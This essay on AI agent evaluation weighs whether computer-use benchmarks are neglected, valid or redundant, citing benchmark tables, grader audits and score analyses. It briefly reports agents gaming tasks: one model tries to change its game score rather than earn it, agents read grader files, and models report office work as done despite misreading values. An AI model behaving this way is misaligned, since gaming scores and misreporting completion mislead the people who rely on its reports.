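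Concern about practical use is older. In *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) argued that language models had begun to act as agents on practical tasks, but researchers still lacked a standard way to test them. Text games offered a fixed list of actions and mostly tested common sense. Simulated homes and video games required vision, which excluded text-only models, and had little to do with what people would use the models for. Their benchmark records how each attempt ends. Unlike a model taking a single-answer exam, an agent may choose an action that the environment doesn't allow or use up its turns, sometimes by repeating itself.

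Three years later, *OSWorld 2.0* stated that evaluation "has not kept pace" with the deployment of agents that already browse the web, manage files and operate desktop programs for users. In its tests, agents handled individual clicks well but lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed instead of asking the user and skipped final checks. A model has little opportunity to make most of these mistakes on exam questions.

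Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* (2025) criticizes AI evaluation more broadly. Yao, who worked on SWE-bench and on OpenAI's browser agent Operator, observes that AI systems have beaten world champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on bar exams, yet have hardly changed the economy. He calls this the "utility problem" and blames it on evaluations that differ from real use in basic ways. For example, an agent in a benchmark receives its instructions and then works alone until it finishes, whereas a customer expects to talk with a service agent throughout. Benchmarks also treat tasks as independent. A Google engineer gets better at fixing a codebase as she gets to know it, but an agent tested on many problems from the same codebase starts afresh each time.

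Yao's example of a better set-up is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model plays the customer. The benchmark gives the agent software tools and a set of company rules, then compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct result. It tests interaction, but the agent has no screen to operate.

Both of Yao's criticisms also apply to most interface benchmarks. OSWorld restores the whole machine before each task, and the agent has nobody to ask. OSWorld 2.0 adds a simulated user who can answer questions, but it also starts every task afresh. Yao is therefore arguing for tests that resemble real use, and a realistic interface is only one part of that. Yao's explanation for the small economic effect is also hard to test, because high costs or slow adoption by companies could account for the effect just as well.

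Convenience may be one reason for the gap. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched the tasks in 43 agent benchmarks with US occupations. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment, and the researchers suggest that developers favour work that is easy to specify and check. Management accounts for 1.4% of the tasks, although the researchers estimate that 88% of its work is digital. The study shows that existing interactive tests cover a narrow range of work, but it can't show that exams crowd them out, because it covers only agent benchmarks.

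### The carry-over view

This view starts from what operating an interface involves:

1. A model mainly has to read the screen, understand the goal and plan the next step.
2. General improvements in vision, reasoning and coding make it better at all of this, even if developers don't target interfaces.
3. Where clicking is slow or unreliable, an agent can often write code that produces the same result.

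Interface scores should therefore rise along with general ability, and a separate interface benchmark should soon add little to what researchers could guess from other tests.

*The Second Half* also contains the fullest explanation of why ability might carry over. OpenAI first planned to turn the web and the computer into games, through projects such as World of Bits, and to train agents on them by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error. The plan never came close to solving computer use, and agents trained in one domain couldn't transfer their skill to another. In Yao's account, these agents lacked the general knowledge that later models got from training on large amounts of text.

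That knowledge wasn't enough either, because clicks and game moves are unlike most text on the internet. In 2019 Yao trained GPT-2 to play text games. It needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and still couldn't play new ones. Yao argues that people do better because they can think before they act. Even in a game they have never seen, a player can reason that a dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help and that a locked chest may contain one.

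In classical theory, adding such thoughts should make learning harder. Yao imagines two boxes, one of which contains $1 million, so a random choice is worth $500,000 on average. If infinitely many empty boxes are added, the expected winnings fall to zero. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because they are unlimited and none directly changes the world. But a model can learn from human writing which thoughts tend to lead to good choices. Yao offers this as an intuition and admits to not fully understanding it.

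The resulting "recipe" combines very large-scale text training with reasoning before acting. According to Yao, it works for software engineering, competition maths and mouse-and-keyboard tasks, and will solve harder benchmarks sooner and sooner. In Yao's hypothetical example, a method designed for one task might improve the results by 5%, while the next general model improves them by 30% without being designed for that task.

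The argument treats two claims as one. The first is that a model that gets better at maths and code also gets better at using interfaces, without practising on them. The second is that the same kind of training works on interfaces when developers apply it there. Yao counts OpenAI's computer-using agent among the recipe's successes, which supports the second claim but doesn't show that the skill would have appeared without practice on screens. If practice is necessary, developers can't tell from exam scores alone how well a model uses a computer, and they still need interface benchmarks to find out whether the practice worked.

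An agent that uses code instead, as it could in the spreadsheet example, doesn't depend on transfer. In *Computer Using AI is Solved* (2026), the consultant Leon Furze reports from his own use that agents now handle increasingly complex tasks. He credits better coding and faster, more reliable vision.

The strongest recent statement on this side is *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It reports that the best models score 98% on office tasks from screenshots alone, and slightly more with code tools, at a half to a third of the cost. The company had planned to build a benchmark but gave up because it found no fair way to make the tasks hard enough to separate the top models on browser use. The carry-over view predicts this result, but the scores don't show how the models acquired the skill. "Solved" also needs qualifying,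 because the models still misread some values on the screen and usually reported the work as done anyway.

### The validity view

Here the doubt is about the inference from a score to an ability:

1. A score is evidence of an ability only if the agent needed that ability to earn it.
2. Agents can pass many interface tasks with little use of the interface.
3. Graders sometimes reject correct work or accept bad work.
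4. Developers test their agents with different harnesses, tools and step budgets.

A published score therefore doesn't by itself show how well a model operates interfaces, and neither does a gap between two scores.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, state the general principle. They are mainly concerned with agents that look up published solutions or read the grader's files, but they point out that a shortcut can spoil a measurement without breaking any rule. They measure the distortion as

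G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score an agent gets with the shortcut and S_intended is its score on the same task without it. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent completes 80% of a set of office tasks with a terminal and 55% with only a mouse and keyboard. If the claim is that it can operate office software, G is 25 points. If the claim is that it can get office work done, using the terminal is a legitimate method and there is no distortion.

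*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a score as the output of a pipeline, "not a direct observation of capability". Errors can enter at four stages. A task may be impossible, like the one in OSWorld that asks for the battery level of a virtual machine without a battery. The record of the attempt may lack the screenshot needed to tell what happened. The grader may reject a valid solution. Finally, an average success rate doesn't show whether an agent failed because of a bad plan or a misplaced click. Developers who treat all four as failures of the agent may try to fix the wrong thing.

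Comparisons between models are open to the same objection. According to Epoch AI's review of OSWorld, one model may score higher than another because it is better at using the interface, at Python or at guessing what an ambiguous instruction means, or because the benchmark's maintainers edited the tasks between the two tests. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether an instruction to "align" a text box to the right was ambiguous, since it could mean moving the box or only the text inside it. An agent that knew how to do both could still fail by choosing the wrong one. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about web agents. They tested the agents under more realistic conditions and found "over-optimism" in earlier results.

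Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) goes further and argues that the scores hide a basic weakness. It attributes agents' good results in 2024 and 2025 to the static pages, clean text descriptions and small set of permitted actions in most benchmarks. It reports that on OSWorld 2.0 the best models often avoid the interface altogether. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source, found the internal address that receives reservations and sent one there. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change its score in a game instead of earning it through play.

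Steelman Labs considers these detours harder than the clicks they replace, and infers that models take them because they can't use interfaces as well as people do. It also cites WebGames, a benchmark of simple browser tasks that require quick reactions and motor control. People succeed on more than 95% of the tasks, and models succeed on far fewer. The company says that more computing won't narrow this gap and calls ever-larger models a "dead end". It proposes a separate component that controls the mouse and keyboard while a large model plans.

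The company is building such a component, which is a reason to check its argument closely. The essay describes four tasks in which the agent bypassed the interface and says the same happened in most of the others, but gives no count. Bypassing the interface also doesn't prove that the agent couldn't click. It may have been cheaper, as code was in the office tests by Artificial Analysis, though editing a file with a script is much easier than working out how a website handles bookings. The essay's description of older benchmarks fits WebArena, with its numbered page elements, better than OSWorld, where models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked from screenshots alone.

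*OSWorld 2.0* attributes agents' failures on its benchmark to poor tracking of the task, not poor control of the interface. Steelman Labs also disagrees with this, arguing in effect that agents spend most of their actions on seeing and clicking, which leaves little for planning and correction. Both explanations could be right if agents click accurately but inefficiently. The company's main figure, a best completion rate of 20.6%, may also be out of date. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported a much higher result in August, but it may be a partial score, which gives credit for unfinished tasks.

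### Where the views are compatible

Computer use is an important ability even if the benchmark scores are doubtful. *OSWorld 2.0* says that high scores on short tasks overstate progress and that the world needs better tests of computer use, so it introduces one. Steelman Labs agrees that most intellectual work depends on using software, and both see a benchmark's faults as a reason to build a better one.

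On the validity view, scores can be too low as well as too high. Steelman Labs thinks the older benchmarks made agents look better than they are, but a grader that rejects correct work makes them look worse. Both errors can occur in the same benchmark and partly cancel out, so the average score can look plausible even when many individual tasks are graded wrongly.

General training could also produce interface skill even if researchers neglect to test it. They would then need interface benchmarks at least once, to discover that the skill had carried over. Artificial Analysis, for example, could call browser-based office work solved only because it had built a test of it. The stronger claims do conflict, because if exam and coding scores closely predict interface scores, interface benchmarks can't also reveal an important ability that those tests miss.

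People can also disagree about how to judge an agent that completes a task by writing code, even when they agree on what it did. Someone who wants the expenses filed will count a working script as success, but someone who wants to know whether the agent can use an unfamiliar program will say the attempt didn't measure that. The carry-over view relies on high interface scores as evidence that general ability makes agents good at using interfaces. If agents earned those scores through code, the scores support only the claim that agents can work around interfaces.

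### Seven questions that divide them

1. How much of current evaluation is interactive? If developers and researchers rarely report interface results, the neglect view gains support. If they already report them as prominently as exam results, the ability may still be important, but it is no longer neglected. Counting benchmarks isn't enough, since one good test that everyone uses may be worth more than twenty that nobody runs.

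2. Is operating an interface a separate ability? A close match between models' exam, coding and interface scores would favour carry-over, while large interface gaps between models with equal exam scores would favour neglect. Another approach is to give models the same tasks with and without interaction. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) did this with 120 tasks, and eight models scored higher on the static versions. A general drop like this could mean only that interaction makes tasks harder. It would be stronger evidence of a separate ability if interaction changed which models did best.

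3. Do the tasks need the interface? Researchers can remove the code tools and see how far scores fall. A large fall would support the validity view's objection to treating the original score as a measure of interface skill. For the carry-over view, it matters more whether code also works on the software people actually use. If many programs and websites offer no such route, interface skill remains necessary and the neglect view is stronger.

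4. Are the graders right? Frequent errors favour the validity view, especially if they affect some agents more than others. If every agent loses the same few points, the ranking survives, but a grader that rejects unusual solutions penalises the agents that find them. Audits have to check passes as well as failures. Dong and colleagues examined only attempts that had received a fail, so their study can't show how often graders accept bad work.

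5. What does one number hide? Suppose agent A always completes the same nine tasks in ten, while agent B has a 90% chance on every task each time. Both average 90%. But if the attempts are independent, B completes a given task eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and A still does so on 90% of tasks. Large differences of this kind, or in cost and harmful side effects, would support the validity view. If the success rate tracks these other qualities closely, the single number is less misleading.

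6. What do long tasks add? If agents fail on them only because small errors accumulate, general improvements in accuracy should solve the problem, as the carry-over view expects. The neglect view gains if failures come from things that short tasks seldom require, such as noticing a new message or remembering a constraint from an hour earlier. Steelman Labs predicts instead that poor control of the interface will remain the bottleneck, however capable the planning model becomes.

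7. Do scores predict success in real use? If agents with higher interface scores also do better on live websites and in people's actual work, the validity view loses much of its force, whatever the faults of individual tasks. The neglect view needs something more, because interface scores would have to predict real performance better than exam and coding scores do. If all of them predict it equally well, the carry-over view is right that a separate benchmark adds little. If none does, Yao's complaint about evaluation applies to interface benchmarks too.

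## How much of current evaluation is interactive

Part of the neglect view is that interactive tests make up too little of current evaluation, a claim that can be checked by counting. Prominent lists are the best place to count, because most published benchmarks get little attention. Five such lists are the results tables from three model launches in autumn 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4) and two indices that combine many tests into one number, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

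### A rule for counting

Each test goes into a group according to how the model has to act:

- **Graphical interface:** it operates a website, phone or desktop over several steps, in at least some of the tasks.
- **Coding or terminal:** it writes or changes code, or works on a computer by typing commands.
- **Tools, search and games:** it acts in some other way, such as calling software functions, searching the web or making moves.
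- **Single answer:** it replies once to a fixed input, even if it may run code or look things up first.

The groups depend on what the model has to do, not on the test's subject. AA-Briefcase, for example, consists of business projects with spreadsheets, emails and chat exports. A person would do this work in office programs, but the agent runs shell commands and code, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so the test counts as terminal work. Cybersecurity tests also count as terminal work. Humanity's Last Exam stays in the single-answer group even when the model may use tools. BrowseComp counts as search because its questions require the model to search the web for facts.

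Entries that fit none of the groups go into a separate column, along with tests whose format is unclear. Of the entries that fit no group, a few are averages of other tests, and others score only a finished product. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reprints a project from the Remote Labor Index in which a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Judges compare the result with a professional's, so the score doesn't show whether the agent used a design program or a script.

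### The 40 rows of the GPT-6 Astra table

OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 40 rows of results under nine headings, including three rows under computer use, six under coding and four under academic tests. Sorting all 40 rows by the rule above groups them differently from these headings.

| Heading | Rows | Graphical interface | Coding or terminal | Tools, search and games | Single answer | Composite or unclear |
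|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Professional | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Coding | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Academic | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Science and health | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Long context | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Abstract reasoning | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **4** | **14** | **3** | **10** | **9** |

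Of the three rows listed under computer use, only OSWorld 2.0 consists entirely of interface tasks. Agents' Last Exam is only partly graphical, and ScreenSpot-Pro tests only the single step of locating an element on the screen. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro but earned a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, so a model that can locate nearly every element may still fail to complete tasks. Two other rows, listed under alignment instead, show how often the model misbehaves while using a computer, with and without an automatic review of its actions.

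Of the 40 rows in the table, 21 are interactive in some way and ten, including the saturated GPQA Diamond, require a single answer. OpenAI puts computer use first in both the table and the text, so it is hard to argue that the company neglects it.

The blank cells fit the neglect view better. The table compares up to six models, and it contains 33 of 36 possible scores in the coding rows, 20 of 24 in the academic rows, and 10 of 18 in the computer-use rows. Three computer-use rows are too few to prove much, but one would expect such gaps if interface tests were harder to run or fewer developers used them.

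### The five lists side by side

These counts use the same rule for all five lists. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* covers 14 tests, and Google DeepMind published 17 rows for Gemini 4.

| List | Entries | Graphical interface | Coding or terminal | Tools, search and games | Single answer | Composite or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 4 | 14 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
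| Gemini 4 | 17 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5.0.1 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 59 | 3 | 13 | 4 | 31 | 8 |

In the three launch tables, 42 of 71 entries are interactive and only 15 require a single answer. Someone else might classify a few entries differently, but not enough to change the pattern. So the complaint that developers evaluate their models mainly with exams is out of date, at least for launches.

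Seven of the 71 entries involve graphical interfaces, and these come from only three tests. Versions of OSWorld 2 appear in all three tables, Agents' Last Exam appears in two, and OpenAI's internal safety test fills two rows. The coding and terminal entries come from well over a dozen tests. A fault in OSWorld 2 would therefore affect much of the public evidence on how well the leading models use a computer, whereas a fault in any one coding test would matter much less.

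In Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, coding and terminal tests make up 55% of the score, a tool-calling test 5% and single-answer tests 40%. The tool-calling test, AutomationBench, simulates applications such as Gmail, Google Sheets and Salesforce. People use these applications on a screen, but the model uses them through APIs, which let programs exchange data. The previous version of the index (4.1.1) had three interactive tests out of nine. The current version has five, but none of them tests the use of a graphical interface.

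Even indices designed around particular jobs leave out tests of operating user interfaces. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes six such indices, for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, with weights based on how often each capability appears in real tasks. The finance index gives 10% of its weight to completing work across spreadsheets, email and accounting tools, but it measures this with AutomationBench, on which a model can do well without opening a spreadsheet program.

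Single-answer tests still make up 53% of the benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* names 59 tests, of which only OSWorld, OSWorld 2.0 and part of TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, involve a graphical interface. Some of the 13 coding tests are also closer to HumanEval than to the more interactive Terminal-Bench. The index includes some old tests by design. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the organisation confirmed that it includes saturated tests such as MMLU, which extend the comparison back to earlier models. Excluding the 14 tests for which Epoch AI relies on developers' own scores, nearly all of them old exams, lowers the single-answer share to 40% and raises the graphical share only from 5% to 7%.

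Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty and gives more credit for success on harder ones, so these shares aren't weights. A model needs only four benchmark scores to enter the index, and none of them has to come from an interface test.

### Which jobs the agent benchmarks cover

Wang and colleagues examined which kinds of work agent benchmarks represent. From O*NET, a US government database of occupations, they built two trees. One divides work into 23 job families with their occupations and tasks, and the other into 41 skills, such as getting information. They used GPT-5 to assign each benchmark task to every branch it involved. The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, many of them nearly identical, so the researchers sampled small batches until further batches added little coverage. They then compared the distribution of the resulting 10,288 tasks with US employment and pay.

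The benchmarks cover 13 of 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of 41 skills (85.4%), but a single task is enough for a family or skill to count as covered. The tasks are distributed much more narrowly, clustering in computing and mathematics. The researchers estimate that 70% of legal work is digital, yet only 0.3% of the tasks are legal. For architecture and engineering, the figures are 71% and 0.7%.

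Among skills, the tasks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and very few involve dealing with other people. The paper reports that the first two skills together account for less than 5% of employment, but its separate figures for them, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. These percentages weight each occupation's employment by how important O*NET rates the skill in that job, so they are not shares of workers.

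Interface benchmarks are fairly broad. OSWorld covers 7 job families and 19 skills, and WebArena covers 9 and 18, compared with 3 and 7 for SWE-bench. But a benchmark doesn't need a graphical interface to be broad, since Terminal-Bench covers 9 job families and 12 skills.

The weakest part of the method is GPT-5's assignment of tasks to jobs. A request to build a music recommendation system could belong to media because of its subject or to computing because it involves programming. Human checkers agreed with GPT-5 about nine times in ten, and most disagreements came from GAIA and ColBench. ColBench supplies 860 of the sampled tasks, more than twice as many as any other benchmark. If GPT-5 tends to choose computing in doubtful cases, the study's main finding is exaggerated, though it probably still holds.

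Some of the mismatch also comes from comparing the tasks with total employment, which includes many jobs that consist largely of physical work software can't do. Management and law are better evidence of a gap, because so much of their work is digital. A task can also belong to the right occupation but represent its work poorly. The paper acknowledges this and reports that 27% of the tasks require only one skill.

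The study shows a shortage of agent tasks in certain occupations, some of which conventional tests cover better. Wang and colleagues note that many of these fields already have plenty of single-step tests, which researchers rarely build into agent evaluations. The study can't show whether graphical interfaces in particular are neglected, because it counts filling in a spreadsheet as working with computers whether the agent uses a mouse or a script.

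### Why interface tests are scarcer

Wang and colleagues infer from the pattern that convenience explains the imbalance, though they don't test this. Interface benchmarks are inconvenient to build. OSWorld took almost five hours of work per task, whereas MMLU's questions were already online and needed only an answer key.

Running the tests is also slow. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly 75. At 40 minutes each, a hundred tasks run one after another would take nearly three days. Running them in parallel shortens the wait, but the cost remains because each attempt needs its own virtual desktop and the model still has to process all the screenshots.

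Interactive benchmarks also need upkeep because live websites change and programs need updates. All three launch tables use OSWorld 2's offline set, which works without internet access. This avoids some of the upkeep but leaves out tasks that need the live web. The benchmark still moved from version 2.0 in OpenAI's table to 2.1 in the two November tables, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

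Results also depend heavily on the agent's environment and instructions, which is why Google DeepMind published a separate document, *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025). On the offline set of OSWorld 2.1, Anthropic reports 83.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, while Google DeepMind reports 76.8% for the same model. The two companies' figures for that model are even further apart on a terminal benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, at 52.6% and 43.3%.

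An index also has to rank many different models, and a test that relies on screenshots excludes models that read only text. This may be one reason the Intelligence Index has no such test, since Artificial Analysis describes the suite as primarily text-based.

But cost and length can't be the whole explanation, because AA-Briefcase allows up to 500 turns per task, five times the usual limit on OSWorld, and still makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index. A terminal is also easier to copy, reset and inspect than a desktop full of programs, and AI companies have their own use for good coding agents. Saturation may play a part too, as it did when Artificial Analysis dropped its planned browser benchmark, so a missing benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that evaluators overlooked the subject.

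### Too few tests, too little weight or the wrong kinds?

If the complaint that interface tests are neglected means that too few exist, the counts don't support it. About a dozen of the 43 benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study use websites, phones or desktops, more than are devoted to software engineering. The 43 don't include AndroidWorld, Windows Agent Arena, UI-CUBE or OS-Omni. Critics of the complaint can fairly reply that dozens of interface benchmarks now exist, and that terminal and tool tests cover interaction in the wider sense well.

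Interface tests have little weight in the headline numbers. They have none in the Intelligence Index or the six professional indices, and they make up at most three of the 59 tests in Epoch AI's index. Whether that is too little depends on what a graphical test would add to the other scores. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives a reason to track computer use separately, guessing that fast and reliable computer use would bring in people who now use AI only through chat. That would make the ability important, but it might still be predictable from other scores.

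The evidence is strongest for the third, that evaluation misses particular kinds of interaction. None of the five lists includes a phone benchmark, although Google DeepMind tested its computer-use model on AndroidWorld in October 2025. The gap is serious because skill on one device may not extend to another, as the uneven OS-Omni results suggest.

Conversation during a task is also rare. The previous Intelligence Index included τ³-Banking, a descendant of τ-bench in which the agent deals with a simulated customer, but the current version doesn't. In AA-Briefcase, the agent is told that it can't interact with the user while it works.

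Benchmarks also rarely test whether models learn from earlier work. AA-Briefcase's projects span several simulated weeks, but the model starts each task afresh, without its previous submissions. One exception is EBR-bench, part of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which a model plays the same long board game repeatedly. According to Epoch AI, models play it reasonably well from the start but have improved little, if at all, with repetition.

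## Whether operating an interface is a separate ability

The neglect view and the carry-over view disagree most directly about whether exam, maths and coding scores predict how well a model operates an interface. Researchers have tested this by analysing large tables of scores and by comparing the length of tasks, measured in human working time, at which models start to fail.

### What raw percentages leave open

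In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0. Each test is as hard as its developers chose to make it, so the higher FrontierMath score doesn't show that the model is better at research maths than at using a computer. Harder maths problems or easier computer tasks would narrow the gap without any change in the model.

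Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but only 20.6% on *OSWorld 2.0*, although both test desktop use. With partial credit, the same *OSWorld 2.0* runs scored 54.8%. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% also includes partial credit, whereas FrontierMath answers are marked simply right or wrong, so the two scores measure different things. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse.

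Comparing models on the same test avoids this problem. Claude Opus 5 scores lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on GPQA Diamond (93.7% to 94.6%) and FrontierMath (73.2% to 83.0%), but higher on OSWorld 2.0 (70.2% to 65.7%). Apart from chance variation, the same model should lead on all three tests if they measure one ability, even if they differ in difficulty.

Chance could explain some of this, because the gaps on GPQA Diamond and OSWorld 2.0 are small. Claude Opus 5 also leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (52.6% to 37.3%) and AutomationBench (26.9% to 18.1%), neither of which has a screen to operate. Its advantage may therefore be in working over many steps, though GPT-5.6 Sol leads on the cybersecurity tests, which also take many steps. Two models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

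### Principal component analysis with twelve numbers

Principal component analysis finds the few patterns that account for most of the differences in a large table. Suppose that four invented models take three tests:

| Model | Exam | Maths | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| C | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| D | 85 | 80 | 75 |

1. Subtract each test's average, which is 50 in all three columns. Analysts usually also rescale the columns, so that a test doesn't count for more just because its scores are more spread out. The spreads here are almost equal, so rescaling would change little.
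2. Find the weights for the three tests that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to one, since otherwise bigger weights would always win. Here the best weights are equal, at about 0.58 each. The resulting total is the first component, and it ranks the models by their average scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80.
3. Check how much of the table this component reproduces. Using a model's average as the prediction for all three of its scores is never wrong by more than 5 points. The squared differences from the column averages add up to 6,200, and the first component accounts for 6,000 of that, or 97%.
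4. Repeat the process on what is left. A and D did 5 points better on the exam than their averages and 5 points worse on the interface test, while B and C did the reverse. This contrast is the second component, and it accounts for the other 3%.

D leads C by 30 points on the exam but by only 10 on the interface test. This suggests that the interface test is not redundant, although the 97% alone might make it seem so.

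The first component's share also depends on which models are in the table. If the four averages were half as far apart, at 35, 45, 55 and 65, and the 5-point differences stayed the same, the share would fall to 88%. A table that mixes very weak and very strong models will therefore almost always have a large first component.

### What the real tables show

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applies this method to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated them from the nearest neighbours in the data.

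The first component, which Epoch AI calls "general capability", accounts for about half the variance. All its weights are positive, including 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.28 for a mock AIME and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. OSWorld isn't among the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights, which suggests that it follows the general trend less closely than those exam, maths and coding tests.

The second component has large positive weights for TheAgentCompany (0.42), a desktop benchmark called OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and a set of tasks in the video game Factorio (0.33). Its largest negative weights are for a test of video understanding (−0.35), a test of predicting where a falling ball will land (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A model that scores high on this component does better on the first group of tests than expected from its general level. The component is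 called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Interface tests separated from exams and maths, but they grouped with other kinds of agent work. However, when Epoch AI compared its components with those from random data of the same shape, it found the second component only borderline significant. That component also lines up closely with two companies, so it may reflect what Anthropic chose to train for more than a natural division between abilities.

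Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, though Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one. The distinction matters for the carry-over view because only in a deep world could developers skip training models to use interfaces and still expect them to do it well.

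In the broadest newer analysis, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, including OSWorld, though only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. They then hid some known scores and predicted them from the rest. Predictions using two components worked best, and all 133 benchmarks have positive weights on the first component.

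Five tests (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 and a competitive programming rating) were enough to predict models' scores on other benchmarks with a median error of 3.93 points. Removing all the benchmarks in the same category as the one being predicted made no clear difference to the predictions. This is good evidence that, in general, performance on one kind of test carries over to others.

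The 3.93-point figure somewhat understates the error, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five tests using the same table and counted the scores on those tests as perfect predictions. In a stricter trial, they predicted the scores of 27 newer models using only data from older models and five randomly chosen scores for each new one, with a median error of 4.83 points. The claim that two components explain over 90% of the variance is based on small parts of the table with no missing scores, one of which had 13 benchmarks but only six models.

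The median prediction error over all the benchmarks is also a poor guide to the error on interface tests, since a few badly predicted benchmarks hardly affect it. Even if the error for OSWorld is typical, it is larger than the 2.6-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. A developer could then use exam scores to estimate roughly where a model will land on OSWorld, but not to decide which of two leading models to use as an agent. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a benchmark with predictable scores can still be necessary, because running it can show where a model fails.

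In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether single-answer questions predict agents' results. From 19 conventional benchmarks, they selected small sets of questions that best predicted 14 models' scores on GAIA and three software engineering benchmarks. As few as 100 questions gave good predictions, with an average error under 4 points for models left out of the fitting. Single answers can therefore capture much of what these interaction benchmarks measure. But none of the four is an interface benchmark, so the study doesn't show whether the same holds when an agent has to operate a screen.

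Other analyses find a stronger general factor, but mostly on similar tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component accounts for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five exam, maths and single-function coding tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The number of factors also varies between analyses. The first analysis of this kind found three among 29 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

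Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It cautions that release dates inflate such figures, since models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* groups 27 benchmarks by how similarly models perform on them. Terminal, software engineering and office-work tests fall into one group, apart from GPQA Diamond and competition maths. But that group also includes chess puzzles, and the essay describes its results as noisy.

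### Two common scales

An item response model puts tests of different difficulty on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index works roughly this way. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI explains that a little extra capability raises the score a lot on a steep benchmark, while a shallow benchmark can distinguish between a wider range of models. The fit estimates capability, difficulty and steepness from the scores of models that have taken several of the same tests.

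A general capability score lets researchers check whether a model's OSWorld score is higher or lower than expected, which they can't tell from raw percentages. But the statistical model behind the general score assumes a single capability, so if interface use were a separate ability, it would show up only as repeated prediction errors. The units are also arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, according to its *FAQ*.

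Human working time is a more natural unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it estimates this by fitting a logistic curve to results on over a hundred tasks, most of them in software:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

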